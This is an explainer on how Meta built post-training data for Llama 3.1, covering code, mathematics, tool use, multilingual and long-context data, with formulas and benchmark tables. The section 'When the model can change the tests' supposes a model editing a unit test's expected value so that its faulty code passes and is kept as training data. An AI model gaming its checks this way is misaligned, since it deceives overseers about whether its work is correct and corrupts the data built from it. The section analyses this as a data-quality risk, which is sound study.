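Branching takes much less compute than training a specialist from scratch, because the copy keeps what the main model has learned. The expert's one trillion tokens of extra training equal about 6% of what Meta used to pre-train the 405B model. Code made up 17% of the pre-training data, or roughly 2.7 trillion tokens, and the expert's extra training added at least 850 billion more. The Llama Team didn't disclose the expert's size or when it branched off.

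Meta had already tried this approach in *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), which continued Llama 2's pre-training on 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text. With 1 trillion extra tokens, the 70B version rose from 30.5% to 53.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. Starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture on code alone with the same training budget.

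Scialom told Latent Space that expert branches are for collecting better annotations. With a stronger model, annotators have to choose between two broken programs less often.

### Why the 405B didn't learn from its own answers

The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when Meta trained them on data generated by a larger, more capable model. But in early experiments, training the 405B model on its own data didn't help and sometimes made it worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures for either result.

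The difference makes sense if training data helps only when it contains something the model lacks. If a model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, about 60% of a large sample of its solutions will be right, so a model that learns to imitate the sample will still be right about 60% of the time.

The mathematics of SFT leads to the same conclusion. Each target answer *y* pushes the parameters in the direction ∇log π(*y*), which makes that answer more likely. If the targets come from the model itself, the average push is

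$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The pushes cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. A finite sample still moves the model a little, but in a random direction, which can make it worse. Meta's case was slightly different because it seems to have started each round of SFT from the pre-trained model. That model could learn from the data, but imitating it perfectly would only have reproduced the model that generated it.

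If the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check, the sum covers fewer answers and no longer cancels:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{passes}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla P(\text{pass})$$

Fine-tuning on answers that passed the checks makes the model more likely to produce passing answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing changes the model in the same direction. This fine-tuning is therefore a simple method related to the online training that Meta later adopted for Llama 4.

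The benefit depends on how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. If a share *p* of the solutions are correct, and the check passes a share *s* of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the share of correct solutions among those that pass is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With *p* = 60%, *s* = 95% and *f* = 20%, this comes to 88%. If the check passes right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the figure stays at 60%, however many solutions the developer discards.

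*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this improvement, here 28 percentage points, the generation-verification gap. The researchers measured it by having models judge their own answers to mathematics problems. Small models such as Llama 2 7B gained nothing with nearly every method of judging. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. This fits Meta's experience, because Meta had no stronger model to judge the 405B's work. Song and colleagues also found that when a model repeatedly trained on answers it had selected itself, the gap disappeared within a few rounds and the answers became less varied.

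Running a program adds information from outside the model, because an interpreter computes what the program does, while a language model can only predict it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models fail to detect flaws in their own code, which a failing test can reveal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reviews work that treats a failing test as an executable counterexample and attributes the value of feedback to that counterexample rather than to a second look at the problem.

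Rejection sampling also trains a model on answers that Llama 3 models wrote, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's finding, because the reward model adds outside information it learned from human comparisons. The code expert also adds information, from its extra training on code. The reward model is a weaker check for programs because it scores the text without running it. The Llama Team didn't specify whether its unsuccessful experiments with the 405B used any selection.

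A model's own answers can sometimes provide a useful signal without outside help. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test datasets, a model's most common answer was right more often than a single answer. This works when correct answers match, as they do for numerical problems. Two correct programs can look different, so a developer can't simply count matching programs.

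In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated retraining on data approved by an imperfect verifier. They proved for linear regression that the model can improve at first but eventually converges to what the verifier treats as correct, including its errors. If Meta's tests missed some kind of bug, more rounds of training on code that passed those tests wouldn't remove it.

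### Writing, testing and repairing programs

Meta used three methods to generate more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. The first produced about 1 million dialogues in which Llama 3 wrote a program and ran it. To get varied problems, Meta showed the model random snippets of real code and asked it to write problems inspired by them.

For example, a snippet that schedules machine maintenance might inspire this problem: "A plant needs water every `interval` days. Its owner waters it just before leaving for `days` days and again on returning. Write a Python function that counts how many times a neighbor must water it in between."

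1. Llama 3 writes a solution. Meta's prompt includes general rules of good programming and asks the model to explain its thinking in comments. Suppose the function returns `days // interval`, where `//` divides and rounds down.
2. A parser and a linter examine the code without running it. They catch errors such as bad syntax or an undefined variable.
3. Llama 3 writes unit tests, which are small checks that compare the function's output with an expected value. Meta runs the tests and the function together in an isolated environment.
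4. One test fails. For a ten-day trip and a plant that needs water every five days, the neighbor has to come only once, on day 5, because the owner is back on day 10. The function returns 2.
5. Llama 3 gets the problem, its faulty code and the error output, and revises the function to return `(days - 1) // interval`.
6. All tests pass, and the dialogue goes into the SFT data. If a dialogue never passes every check, Meta leaves it out.

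| Trip length and watering interval | Correct answer | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, every 3 days | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 days, every 5 days | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 days, every 7 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 days, every 5 days (no test) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The revision fixes one bug but introduces another. The function now returns −1 for a trip of zero days, but no test covers that case, so Meta would have kept the dialogue. The Llama Team acknowledged that these checks only approximate correctness.

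About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected. The Llama Team took this as a sign that the model had learned from the feedback, although each correction happened within a dialogue, before the model trained on it. The team didn't report how many solutions never passed.

Repairing failed solutions is an important change from Code Llama. For that model, Rozière and colleagues generated about 52,000 distinct questions, had the 7B model write tests and ten solutions for each, and kept the first solution that passed. This left about 14,000 examples and discarded nearly three quarters of the questions. Repair saves some of the problems that a model can't solve on its first try, which are often the ones it can learn most from.

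The dialogues may also teach debugging if Meta kept the failed attempt and the error message in them, but the Llama Team doesn't specify this. *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes a more recent code model whose training data still includes repairs after a failure, along with direct solutions and improvements to working programs. Practice with feedback can also improve first attempts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to revise its answers using a verifier's comments. Only the final answer earned a reward, but the model's first answers also improved, even without the verifier.

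### When the model can change the tests

After a failed test, Llama 3 could change either the code or the test. Changing the test is sometimes right, because the model wrote the tests too and may have made a mistake in them. But in the plant example, the model could have changed the expected answer from 1 to 2. The faulty function would then have passed, and Meta would have trained on it as a correct solution. The Llama Team didn't report how often the model changed its tests or whether anyone reviewed the changes.

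Tests can be misleading even if nobody changes them afterwards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that model-written tests tend to share the errors of the code they accompany. If Llama 3 wrongly calculates that the neighbor has to come on day 10, it may make that mistake in both the function and the test. Meta's method was open to this because the model wrote tests for each problem and solution together. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this kind of checking as itself a source of failure and studies what outside check is needed to catch the resulting failures.

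Imperfect tests can still be much better than none. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026), a model chose between its solutions by running tests it had written, which added 7.4 percentage points to its score. Under the formula above, if changed or missing tests let through 50% of wrong solutions instead of 20%, the share of correct solutions in the training data would fall from 88% to 74%, which is still well above 60%.

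### Translation and backtranslation

Meta's second method was to translate programs from common languages such as Python and C++ into less common ones such as TypeScript and PHP, for which it had less training data. Llama 3 wrote the translations, and Meta checked them by parsing, compiling and running them. The Llama Team reported significant gains in the less common languages but gave no before-and-after scores. It also didn't report the number of translations, but the other two methods account for about 2.2 million of the roughly 2.7 million examples, so there may have been around half a million.

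Translation has an advantage over inventing new problems, because the original program already defines the correct behavior. A developer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This catches more errors than only checking that the translation runs, but the Llama Team doesn't specify whether it compared outputs.

The third method, backtranslation, produced about 1.2 million dialogues on explaining, documenting, generating and debugging code. Running a program doesn't show whether an explanation of it is good, so Meta tested the explanations indirectly.

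1. Llama 3 receives a code snippet from the pre-training data and writes, for example, an explanation of it.
2. Llama 3 then tries to write the code again from the explanation alone.
3. Llama 3 compares the new code with the original and grades how faithful it is. Meta keeps the examples with the highest grades.

If an explanation of the watering function left out that the owner waters the plant on returning, the reconstructed code would probably count one visit too many. The outside information here is the original code, which the model only has to compare with its own version. However, an explanation could do well by repeating the code line by line, which would be accurate but not very useful to a reader.

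### A strict filter that removed hard problems

Meta couldn't check all the code in its rejection-sampled answers by running it. Many answers mixed code with ordinary text, and some users had asked for pseudocode or a change to a few lines of a larger program. Meta therefore had earlier versions of Llama 3 score each answer, with one point for correct code and one for good style. It kept only the answers that received both points.

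The filter lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed a disproportionate number of examples with hard prompts. To fix this, Meta revised the answers to some of the hardest examples until they got both points. The Llama Team reported that this balance of quality and difficulty gave the best results.

Nvidia found a similar effect with real tests instead of a judge. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (*OpenCodeReasoning*, 2025) fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on solutions that DeepSeek R1 had written for programming contest problems. They compared three training sets by scoring the resulting models on LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, two benchmarks of such problems.

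| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Only solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Only solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The failed solutions made better training data because they belonged to harder problems. Errors in the final program may also matter less when each example includes a long chain of reasoning from a stronger model, as in this experiment. But the experiment doesn't show that wrong answers make better training data than right answers to the same problems. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), filtering generated code for correctness improved first attempts on all three benchmarks but had little effect on the chance of success over many attempts.

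Revising the answers lets a developer keep the hard prompts without training on known mistakes. But Meta's judge was another Llama model, so Meta could revise an answer until it passed and still leave in a bug that the judge couldn't detect.

System prompts during rejection sampling improved the style of the code. For example, when the model wrote a C# function to count the ways to climb a staircase, the system prompt led it to add comments, choose clearer variable names, and store only the last two results instead of a whole list.

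### Mathematics

Good mathematics problems were scarce, especially difficult ones, so Meta turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers. It also listed mathematical skills, identified those in which the model did poorly, and asked people to write problems that used those skills.

Few of these problems came with step-by-step solutions, so Llama 3 wrote several for each, and Meta kept those that reached the correct final answer. Llama 3 also judged whether each solution was valid. Song and colleagues found that medium-sized models, including the 8B Llama 3 models, sometimes gained nothing from checking their own answers when they only labeled them correct or incorrect, but that asking medium and large models to explain their judgment always helped.

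A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. For example, a student can "simplify" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and still get the correct answer, 1/4. A model trained on this solution would learn a method that fails for almost every other fraction. Meta therefore trained two kinds of reward model to filter out bad reasoning. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a stepwise reward model scores each step and can reject an invalid one, such as crossing out the sixes.

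For harder problems, Meta combined stepwise reward models with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a solution step by step, tries several possible next steps, and spends more effort on the branches that look most promising. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and even 30 attempts give only a 17% chance of at least one correct solution. If the model instead writes four candidates for each step and a perfect reward model picks a correct one whenever there is one, the chance of success is

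$$(1 - 0.4^4)^{10} \approx 77\%$$

This takes 40 candidate steps, whereas 30 complete attempts take 300. Real reward models make mistakes, so the actual advantage is smaller.

Meta also had Llama 3 solve problems with a mixture of text and Python code, and ran the code to eliminate invalid solutions. This catches calculation errors, but a program can still run correctly and compute the wrong quantity if the model misinterpreted the problem. Finally, Meta prompted Llama 3 to correct some of its own incorrect solutions, much as it did with failed programs.

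The Llama Team didn't report how many mathematics examples each method produced or how much each one contributed.

### Scores in 2024 and since

The table shows the Llama 3.1 models' scores before and after post-training. MBPP is another set of short Python problems, while GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 37.2 → 72.6 | 58.5 → 80.5 | 61.0 → 89.0 |
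| MBPP | 47.6 → 60.8 | 66.2 → 75.4 | 73.4 → 78.8 |
| GSM8K | 57.2 → 84.5 | 83.7 → 95.1 | 89.0 → 96.8 |
| MATH | 20.3 → 51.9 | 41.4 → 68.0 | 53.8 → 73.8 |

The gains are large, but they come from all of post-training, not only the methods described here. Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, which Song and colleagues warn can raise scores even when the underlying answers don't change.

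In July 2024, the 405B was close to the best models from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.2% on HumanEval and 76.6% on MATH, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.0% and 71.1%. But in Meta's human evaluations, the 405B trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning.

HumanEval itself has too few tests to catch every wrong solution. The 405B model scored 89.0% on HumanEval but 82.3% on HumanEval+, which adds tests for the same problems, so about one in thirteen of the solutions that passed the original tests was wrong.

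The 405B was also weaker in other programming languages. MultiPL-E translates the HumanEval and MBPP problems out of Python.

| Problems | C++ | Java | PHP | Shell | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From HumanEval | 82.0 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 57.6 | 54.4 |
| From MBPP | 67.5 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 43.7 | 53.1 |

Scores for PHP, the language in Meta's published translation example, were about the same as those for C++ and Java, or higher. C# may have scored low because it wasn't on Meta's list of priority languages, though shell scripting was on the list and scored no higher overall.

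Some benchmark problems had probably appeared in the pre-training data. Meta estimated that 41% of GSM8K problems overlapped with that data, but that the overlap added only 1.3 points to the 405B model's score. For HumanEval and MBPP, Meta's method found so much overlap that the company couldn't estimate the effect. Meta removed exact copies of benchmark prompts from the post-training data, but this wouldn't catch reworded ones.

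Leading models in late 2026 are far better than Llama 3.1 405B at code and mathematics, and tests of short functions and school mathematics no longer distinguish the leading models from one another. By 2025, developers had already turned to harder tests such as LiveCodeBench, on which Ahmad and colleagues reached 61.8% with a 32B model trained only with SFT, compared with 65.6% for DeepSeek R1. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that an 8B model scored 39.0% after SFT on a stronger model's answers, and that reinforcement learning added 14.6 points.

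## Training data for tools, other languages and long documents

Meta could check code by running it and mathematics by comparing final answers, but such checks help less with tools, other languages and long documents. Running a web search shows whether it works, but not whether it was needed, and no simple test can grade a conversation in Hindi or a summary of a novel. Human judgment was also limited, because comparing two answers about a book requires reading it. Meta changed the standard loop differently for each capability.

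### One tool call from start to finish

A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a request that another program carries out. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to use the Brave search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, a service that solves mathematical and scientific problems. Meta's developer documentation page *Llama 3.1* shows one request from start to finish.

1. The system prompt turns on the Python environment and lists Brave Search and Wolfram Alpha as available tools.
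2. A user asks for help with the equation *x*³ − 4*x*² + 6*x* − 24 = 0.
3. The model writes `wolfram_alpha.call(query="solve x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0")`, followed by a marker that ends the message but not the model's turn.
4. At this marker, the developer's software pauses the model and sends the request to Wolfram Alpha, which returns *x* = 4 and *x* = ±*i*√6.
5. The software adds the result to the conversation, labeled as tool output.
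6. The model writes a sentence giving the user the solutions, followed by a marker that ends its turn.

The solutions are right, since the left side factors into (*x* − 4)(*x*² + 6). The assistant's turn here contains two messages, one for a machine and one for the user, instead of the single message in an ordinary conversation. Meta therefore designed a new chat format with separate markers for the end of a message and the end of a turn.

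A model can call a tool correctly and still give a wrong answer. In another example on the same page, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model calls a weather function with the right city and receives a forecast that mentions low clouds forming overnight. In its final answer, the model describes the weather in Menlo Park and predicts clear skies.

### Comparing one message at a time

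For tool use, Meta had annotators compare two versions of a single message, given the same conversation so far, because comparing only complete answers couldn't have shown the model which of its messages went wrong. If both versions had major problems, the annotator edited one of them. The chosen or edited message then became part of the conversation, and the annotator moved on to the next one. Annotators judged both the model's tool calls and its reasoning about their results, but they couldn't rank or edit the results themselves.

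Suppose a task takes four messages, and the model writes each one acceptably 80% of the time. A complete attempt then has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of containing no major problem. If annotators compared two complete attempts, both would contain a major problem about 35% of the time. If they compared two versions of a single message, both versions would be unacceptable only 4% of the time, and an annotator could edit the message before the conversation continued.

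Every annotated conversation continues from a message that a person has approved. This may be a drawback, because in real use nobody corrects a bad tool call and the model has to recover from its own mistakes. Meta partly addressed this by collecting annotations for cases in which a tool call didn't produce a satisfactory answer.

Meta also left out rejection sampling for tools because it brought no gains on tool benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that many tool calls can be sensibly written in only a few ways, so twenty attempts at the Wolfram Alpha request above would be nearly identical.

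### From synthetic calls to human annotation

Meta first used synthetic data from earlier Llama 3 checkpoints to teach the model the basics of calling tools, so that annotators would not have to rewrite most messages.

The simplest examples used one tool call. Meta showed Llama 3 a few sample prompts and had it write more prompts that required a tool, such as questions about events after its training data ended. The model then wrote a call for each prompt. Meta ran the call and added the output to the conversation, and the model wrote a final answer. Meta removed about 30% of these examples because the call couldn't run or the formatting was wrong. This filter is weaker than the unit tests Meta used for code, because it misses calls that run but retrieve the wrong information, such as a search for last year's election results when the user asked about this year's.

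The next examples needed at least two tool calls. For instance, a model could search for last month's rainfall in two cities, then use Python to calculate which had more and by what percentage. Llama 3 wrote solutions that alternated between reasoning and tool calls. Meta also prepared tasks around uploaded files in 12 formats, including PDFs, spreadsheets and Python code. The tasks were to summarize a file, fix bugs, speed up code, or analyze and plot data.

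Annotators then took on harder tasks as the model improved. They began with single-turn tool use, moved on to tool use in longer dialogues, and finally worked on data analysis and multi-step tasks, some of which required more than three steps.

The Llama Team didn't specify whether the SFT loss included the tool output in these examples. If it did, the model would have learned to predict search results as well as request them, which could encourage it to make results up.

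### When not to call a tool

All of the synthetic prompts described so far required a tool, so a model trained only on them could learn to call one even to add 2 and 3. To prevent this, Meta varied the system prompts so that the model would use a tool only when the developer had turned it on. It also added easy questions from existing mathematics and question-answering datasets, with tools turned on in the system prompt but not used in the answers.

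This seems to have worked less well for the smallest model. Meta warned developers that the 8B model can't reliably hold a conversation while its prompt contains tool definitions. It advised them to remove the definitions for ordinary chat, or to use the 70B or 405B model to combine chat with tool use.

### Functions taken from real code

Developers also want a model to use their own functions, which it has never seen. In zero-shot tool use, or function calling, the prompt describes the available functions, and the model must choose one and fill in its arguments. The core tools use Python syntax, but developers can describe their own functions in JSON, a common format for structured data.

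To get varied training examples, Meta extracted function calls and their definitions from the Stack, a large collection of public source code. It removed functions that lacked documentation or couldn't run, then had Llama 3 write a user request to match each remaining call. Because a programmer had already written the correct call, the model only had to write the request.

Some examples contained nested calls, in which the result of one function becomes the input of another, such as looking up a temperature in Celsius and then converting it to Fahrenheit. Others contained parallel calls, such as separate requests for the temperatures in Lisbon and Porto. For longer dialogues, Meta gave several copies of Llama 3 different roles. Together, the copies generated a subject area, its functions, the user's requests, the calls and the responses.

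### How well the models used tools

All four benchmarks in the table test function calling with unfamiliar functions. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 76.1 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Nexus | 38.5 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |
| API-Bank | 82.6 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
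| API-Bench | 8.2 | 29.7 | 35.3 | 41.4 | 60.0 |

Llama 3 405B was among the best models of July 2024 on three of the four tool-use benchmarks. Its lead over GPT-4o on Nexus is within the margin of error, which is about four points for each model. On API-Bench, it was far behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The BFCL scores depend heavily on the version of the test. When Meta released Llama 3.3, it used version 2, on which Llama 3.1 70B and 405B scored about seven points lower than in the table. *LoopTool* (2025) describes a broader third version with 4,951 cases, including 1,000 dialogues with several turns. For these, the grader compares the state of a simulated system after each turn with the correct state, so a model's calls have to produce the right result as well as look plausible.

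None of these benchmarks measures how well Llama 3.1 used its three core tools, which were the focus of Meta's message-by-message annotation. Meta tested one of them, the Python interpreter, in a human evaluation with 2,000 prompts. Evaluators clearly preferred the 405B model to GPT-4o for running code and making plots, but preferred GPT-4o for tasks with uploaded files. Meta didn't publish a version trained on comparisons of whole answers, so the benefit of comparing single messages is unknown.

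### A temporary expert for other languages

Llama 3.1 officially supports English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Only about 8% of the pre-training data was multilingual, so the general model was weaker in the seven languages other than English and gave annotators poorer answers to compare. Meta therefore branched off a separate multilingual expert model, as it had done for code, and continued pre-training it on a mix with 90% multilingual tokens. Meta then post-trained the expert and used it to collect annotations until the main model had finished pre-training.

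Meta seems not to have used the multilingual expert after that, unlike the code expert, and didn't explain why. The main model may have caught up with it, since Meta raised the share of non-English text during pre-training.

The SFT data for these languages came from four sources.

| Source | Share of multilingual SFT data | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets for other language tasks | 44.2% | Exam questions and parallel texts, rewritten as dialogues |
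| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% | Synthetic mathematics problems |
| Rejection sampling | 18.8% | Model-written answers to annotators' prompts |
| Human annotations | 2.4% | Mostly open-ended prompts from linguists and native speakers |

Meta took parallel texts, which are passages that exist in two languages, from the news site Global Voices and from Wikimedia. Before training on them, it put them into templates that resemble a real conversation about translating or learning a language, and used automatic filters to remove poor translations and passages in the wrong language.

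### Keeping an answer in one language

Meta applied rejection sampling to multilingual prompts but had to deal with code-switching, in which an answer slips into another language. The temperature setting affects how often this happens. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*_*i*, sampling at temperature *T* changes it to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Suppose an answer in Thai has 20 points where the model gives a Thai word a 95% probability and an English word 5%.

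| Temperature | Chance of English at each point | Chance that the whole answer stays in Thai |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.2 | Less than 0.0001% | More than 99.99% |

Rejection sampling needs candidates that differ from one another, and a low temperature makes them more alike. In early rounds, Meta therefore chose a random temperature between 0.2 and 1. It found that high temperatures could produce creative and inspiring answers but also unnatural switches between languages. In the last round, it used a fixed temperature of 0.6 as a compromise.

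*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measured how temperature affects Cohere's Command R model. At a temperature of 1, an average of 83.5% of answers passed a check for words in the wrong language. The rate was 72.0% for Japanese and 69.5% for Chinese.

Lowering the temperature makes wrong-language errors more frequent when the model's most likely token is in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points at which Qwen3-8B might switch languages, using text chosen to provoke the problem, and found that the most likely token was in the wrong language in 57% of cases. A token in the right language was almost always among the top three, so sampling several answers could still produce a good one.

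Meta therefore also checked that each candidate answer matched the prompt's language and script before the reward model scored it. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, and an answer in Devanagari wouldn't match such a prompt. Without this check, the reward model might have given an answer the highest score for its content even though it was in the wrong language or script.

### Why Meta translated only mathematics

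Meta mostly avoided translating its large English SFT dataset into the other seven languages, because machine translation often produces stilted text, known as translationese, and can introduce biases about names, gender and culture. Even a perfect translation would keep the subjects that interest English speakers, such as tipping in American restaurants.

Meta made an exception for synthetic mathematics problems and translated them. Their language is simple, and the Llama Team found few or no quality issues in the translations. Mathematics also suits translation because the correct answer is the same in every language, so a solution that Meta had checked in English remains valid.

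The Llama Team reported strong gains from this data on MGSM, the multilingual version of GSM8K, but didn't give the score without the data. The following table compares results in English with results in other languages. Meta translated the MMLU questions with Google Translate.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, in English | 84.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| MGSM | 68.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 |
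| MMLU, in English | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, average of seven other languages | 58.6 | 78.2 | 83.2 |

The gap between English and non-English scores was smaller for larger models. In mathematics, it fell from about 16 points for the 8B model to 5 for the 405B, although the English and multilingual tests used different prompts. On MMLU, it fell from about 11 points to 4.

The 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MGSM and beat an early 2024 version of GPT-4 by 5.7 points. Yet when people compared answers to prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, they preferred GPT-4's. The training data may help explain this, because exam questions, parallel texts and mathematics made up 79% of the multilingual SFT data, and only about a fifth was responses to open-ended prompts that resemble everyday use.

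### Why short examples damaged long-context ability

Meta first pre-trained Llama 3.1 on short sequences because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. It then extended the context window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text. Each stage lasted until the model's scores on short tasks had recovered and it could always find a "needle", a fact hidden in a long text.

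SFT with Meta's existing recipe, which used only short examples, made the model significantly worse at long-context tasks. Meta had to add long examples, but having people write them would have been impractical because they would have had to read very long documents. It therefore relied mainly on earlier versions of Llama 3 to create three kinds of data.

- **Question answering.** Meta split long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had the model write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. In training, the model received the whole document and had to find the relevant part.
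- **Summaries.** The model summarized each chunk and then summarized the summaries. It also wrote questions based on these summaries, which require an understanding of the whole document.
- **Code repositories.** Meta looked for Python files that at least five other files in a repository relied on. It removed one such file and asked the model to identify the files that depended on it and write the missing code.

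Splitting the documents allowed a model with a short context window to produce training data for a longer one. A document of 128,000 tokens has 16 chunks. If each chunk's summary is 400 tokens long, all 16 total 6,400 tokens and fit into the 8,000-token window for the final summary. But no model reads the whole document. If chapter 2 mentions a key and chapter 14 a locked drawer, the chunk summaries may omit both because neither seems important within its own chunk.

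### How 0.1% of the examples became 5% of the text

Meta found that the best balance between short and long tasks came from making about 0.1% of the SFT examples long. Long examples made up 0.11% of the final mix and averaged 38,136 tokens, while the average for the whole mix was 846. Their share of the tokens was therefore

$$\frac{0.0011 \times 38{,}136}{846} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. In a set of 100,000 examples, 110 would be long, and these would contain about 4.2 million of the 84.6 million tokens. If Meta had raised the share of long examples to 1%, they would have supplied about a third of all tokens, though a far smaller share of the answer tokens that count towards the SFT loss.

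Other researchers disagree about whether SFT needs any long examples. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes ProLong, a model that Princeton researchers built from the 8B assistant in the April release. They extended its context window with 40 billion tokens of additional pre-training, then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations that are each at most about 4,100 tokens long. They also tried replacing part of UltraChat with synthetic questions and summaries based on long documents.

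| Long data, as a share of tokens | Average long-context score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

The ProLong researchers got their best results with short data alone, even when a stronger model wrote the synthetic examples. Meta's 5% falls in the range where they lost about two points. They suggested that the size of the SFT dataset might explain the difference. Meta probably fine-tuned on far more short examples, which could gradually erode long-context ability, and the long examples may have prevented this. This fits Meta's report that long-context ability declined during short-only SFT.

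Other studies offer mixed evidence on whether SFT needs long examples. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) reports strong long-context results after SFT on 100,000 examples of fewer than 8,000 tokens each. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) also found that models tuned on short contexts can handle longer ones, but its method for synthesizing long contexts improved results on a benchmark of document tasks. *Instella* (2025) reports that synthetic long examples, which made up 60% of the SFT tokens, clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter model. That model became worse at some short tasks after its long-context training. Meta was trying to balance the same trade-off, although its best mix contained far less long data.

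### Why DPO could stay short

Meta used only short examples for DPO, and this didn't harm long-context performance as long as the SFT model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because DPO used fewer training steps than SFT, which gave the model less opportunity to forget. The DPO loss may also have helped, since its gradient shrinks as the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows.

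*Instella* provides some independent support. Its DPO stage used examples of at most about 2,000 tokens, and the model still improved on long-context tasks.

This saved Meta a lot of expense, because comparisons as long as the long SFT examples would have had about 37 times as many tokens as its average comparison. Annotators would also have had to read each document before choosing an answer.

### How much of the context window the models could use

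Llama 3.1 appeared to handle long documents very well in Meta's own tests. InfiniteBench contains questions about entire novels, and QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about shorter texts. In the multi-needle test, Meta hid four facts in a text and asked the model for two of them.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | 65.1 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
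| InfiniteBench, open questions | 27.1 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 |
| QuALITY | 81.0 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Multi-needle | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

Some of these differences mean little. The QuALITY scores and their margins of error are consistent with a test of only 21 questions. If so, the 405B answered one more question correctly than the 70B or GPT-4o. The 70B's lead over the 405B on open questions is also within the margins of error.

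Finding a needle is an easy test because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks, such as ignoring similar but irrelevant needles, following a chain of variables and finding the most frequent words in a text. It counted a length as usable if a model scored above 85.6% at that length, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens.

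| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Longest usable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | More than 128K |

By this standard, the 70B could use half of its advertised context and the 8B a quarter, although the 8B missed the threshold at 64,000 tokens by less than a point. At the full length, the 70B's score fell sharply, to well below the 8B's. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and Hsieh and colleagues warned that they hadn't shown that their artificial tasks predict performance on realistic ones.

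Tests with real books support the same conclusion. NoCha gives a model two contradictory claims about a recent novel, and the model must judge both correctly, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. According to *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.0% on books of less than 75,000 tokens but 25.0% on books of 75,000 to 127,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 25% on both groups of books, while GPT-4o scored 55.6% and 58.4%.

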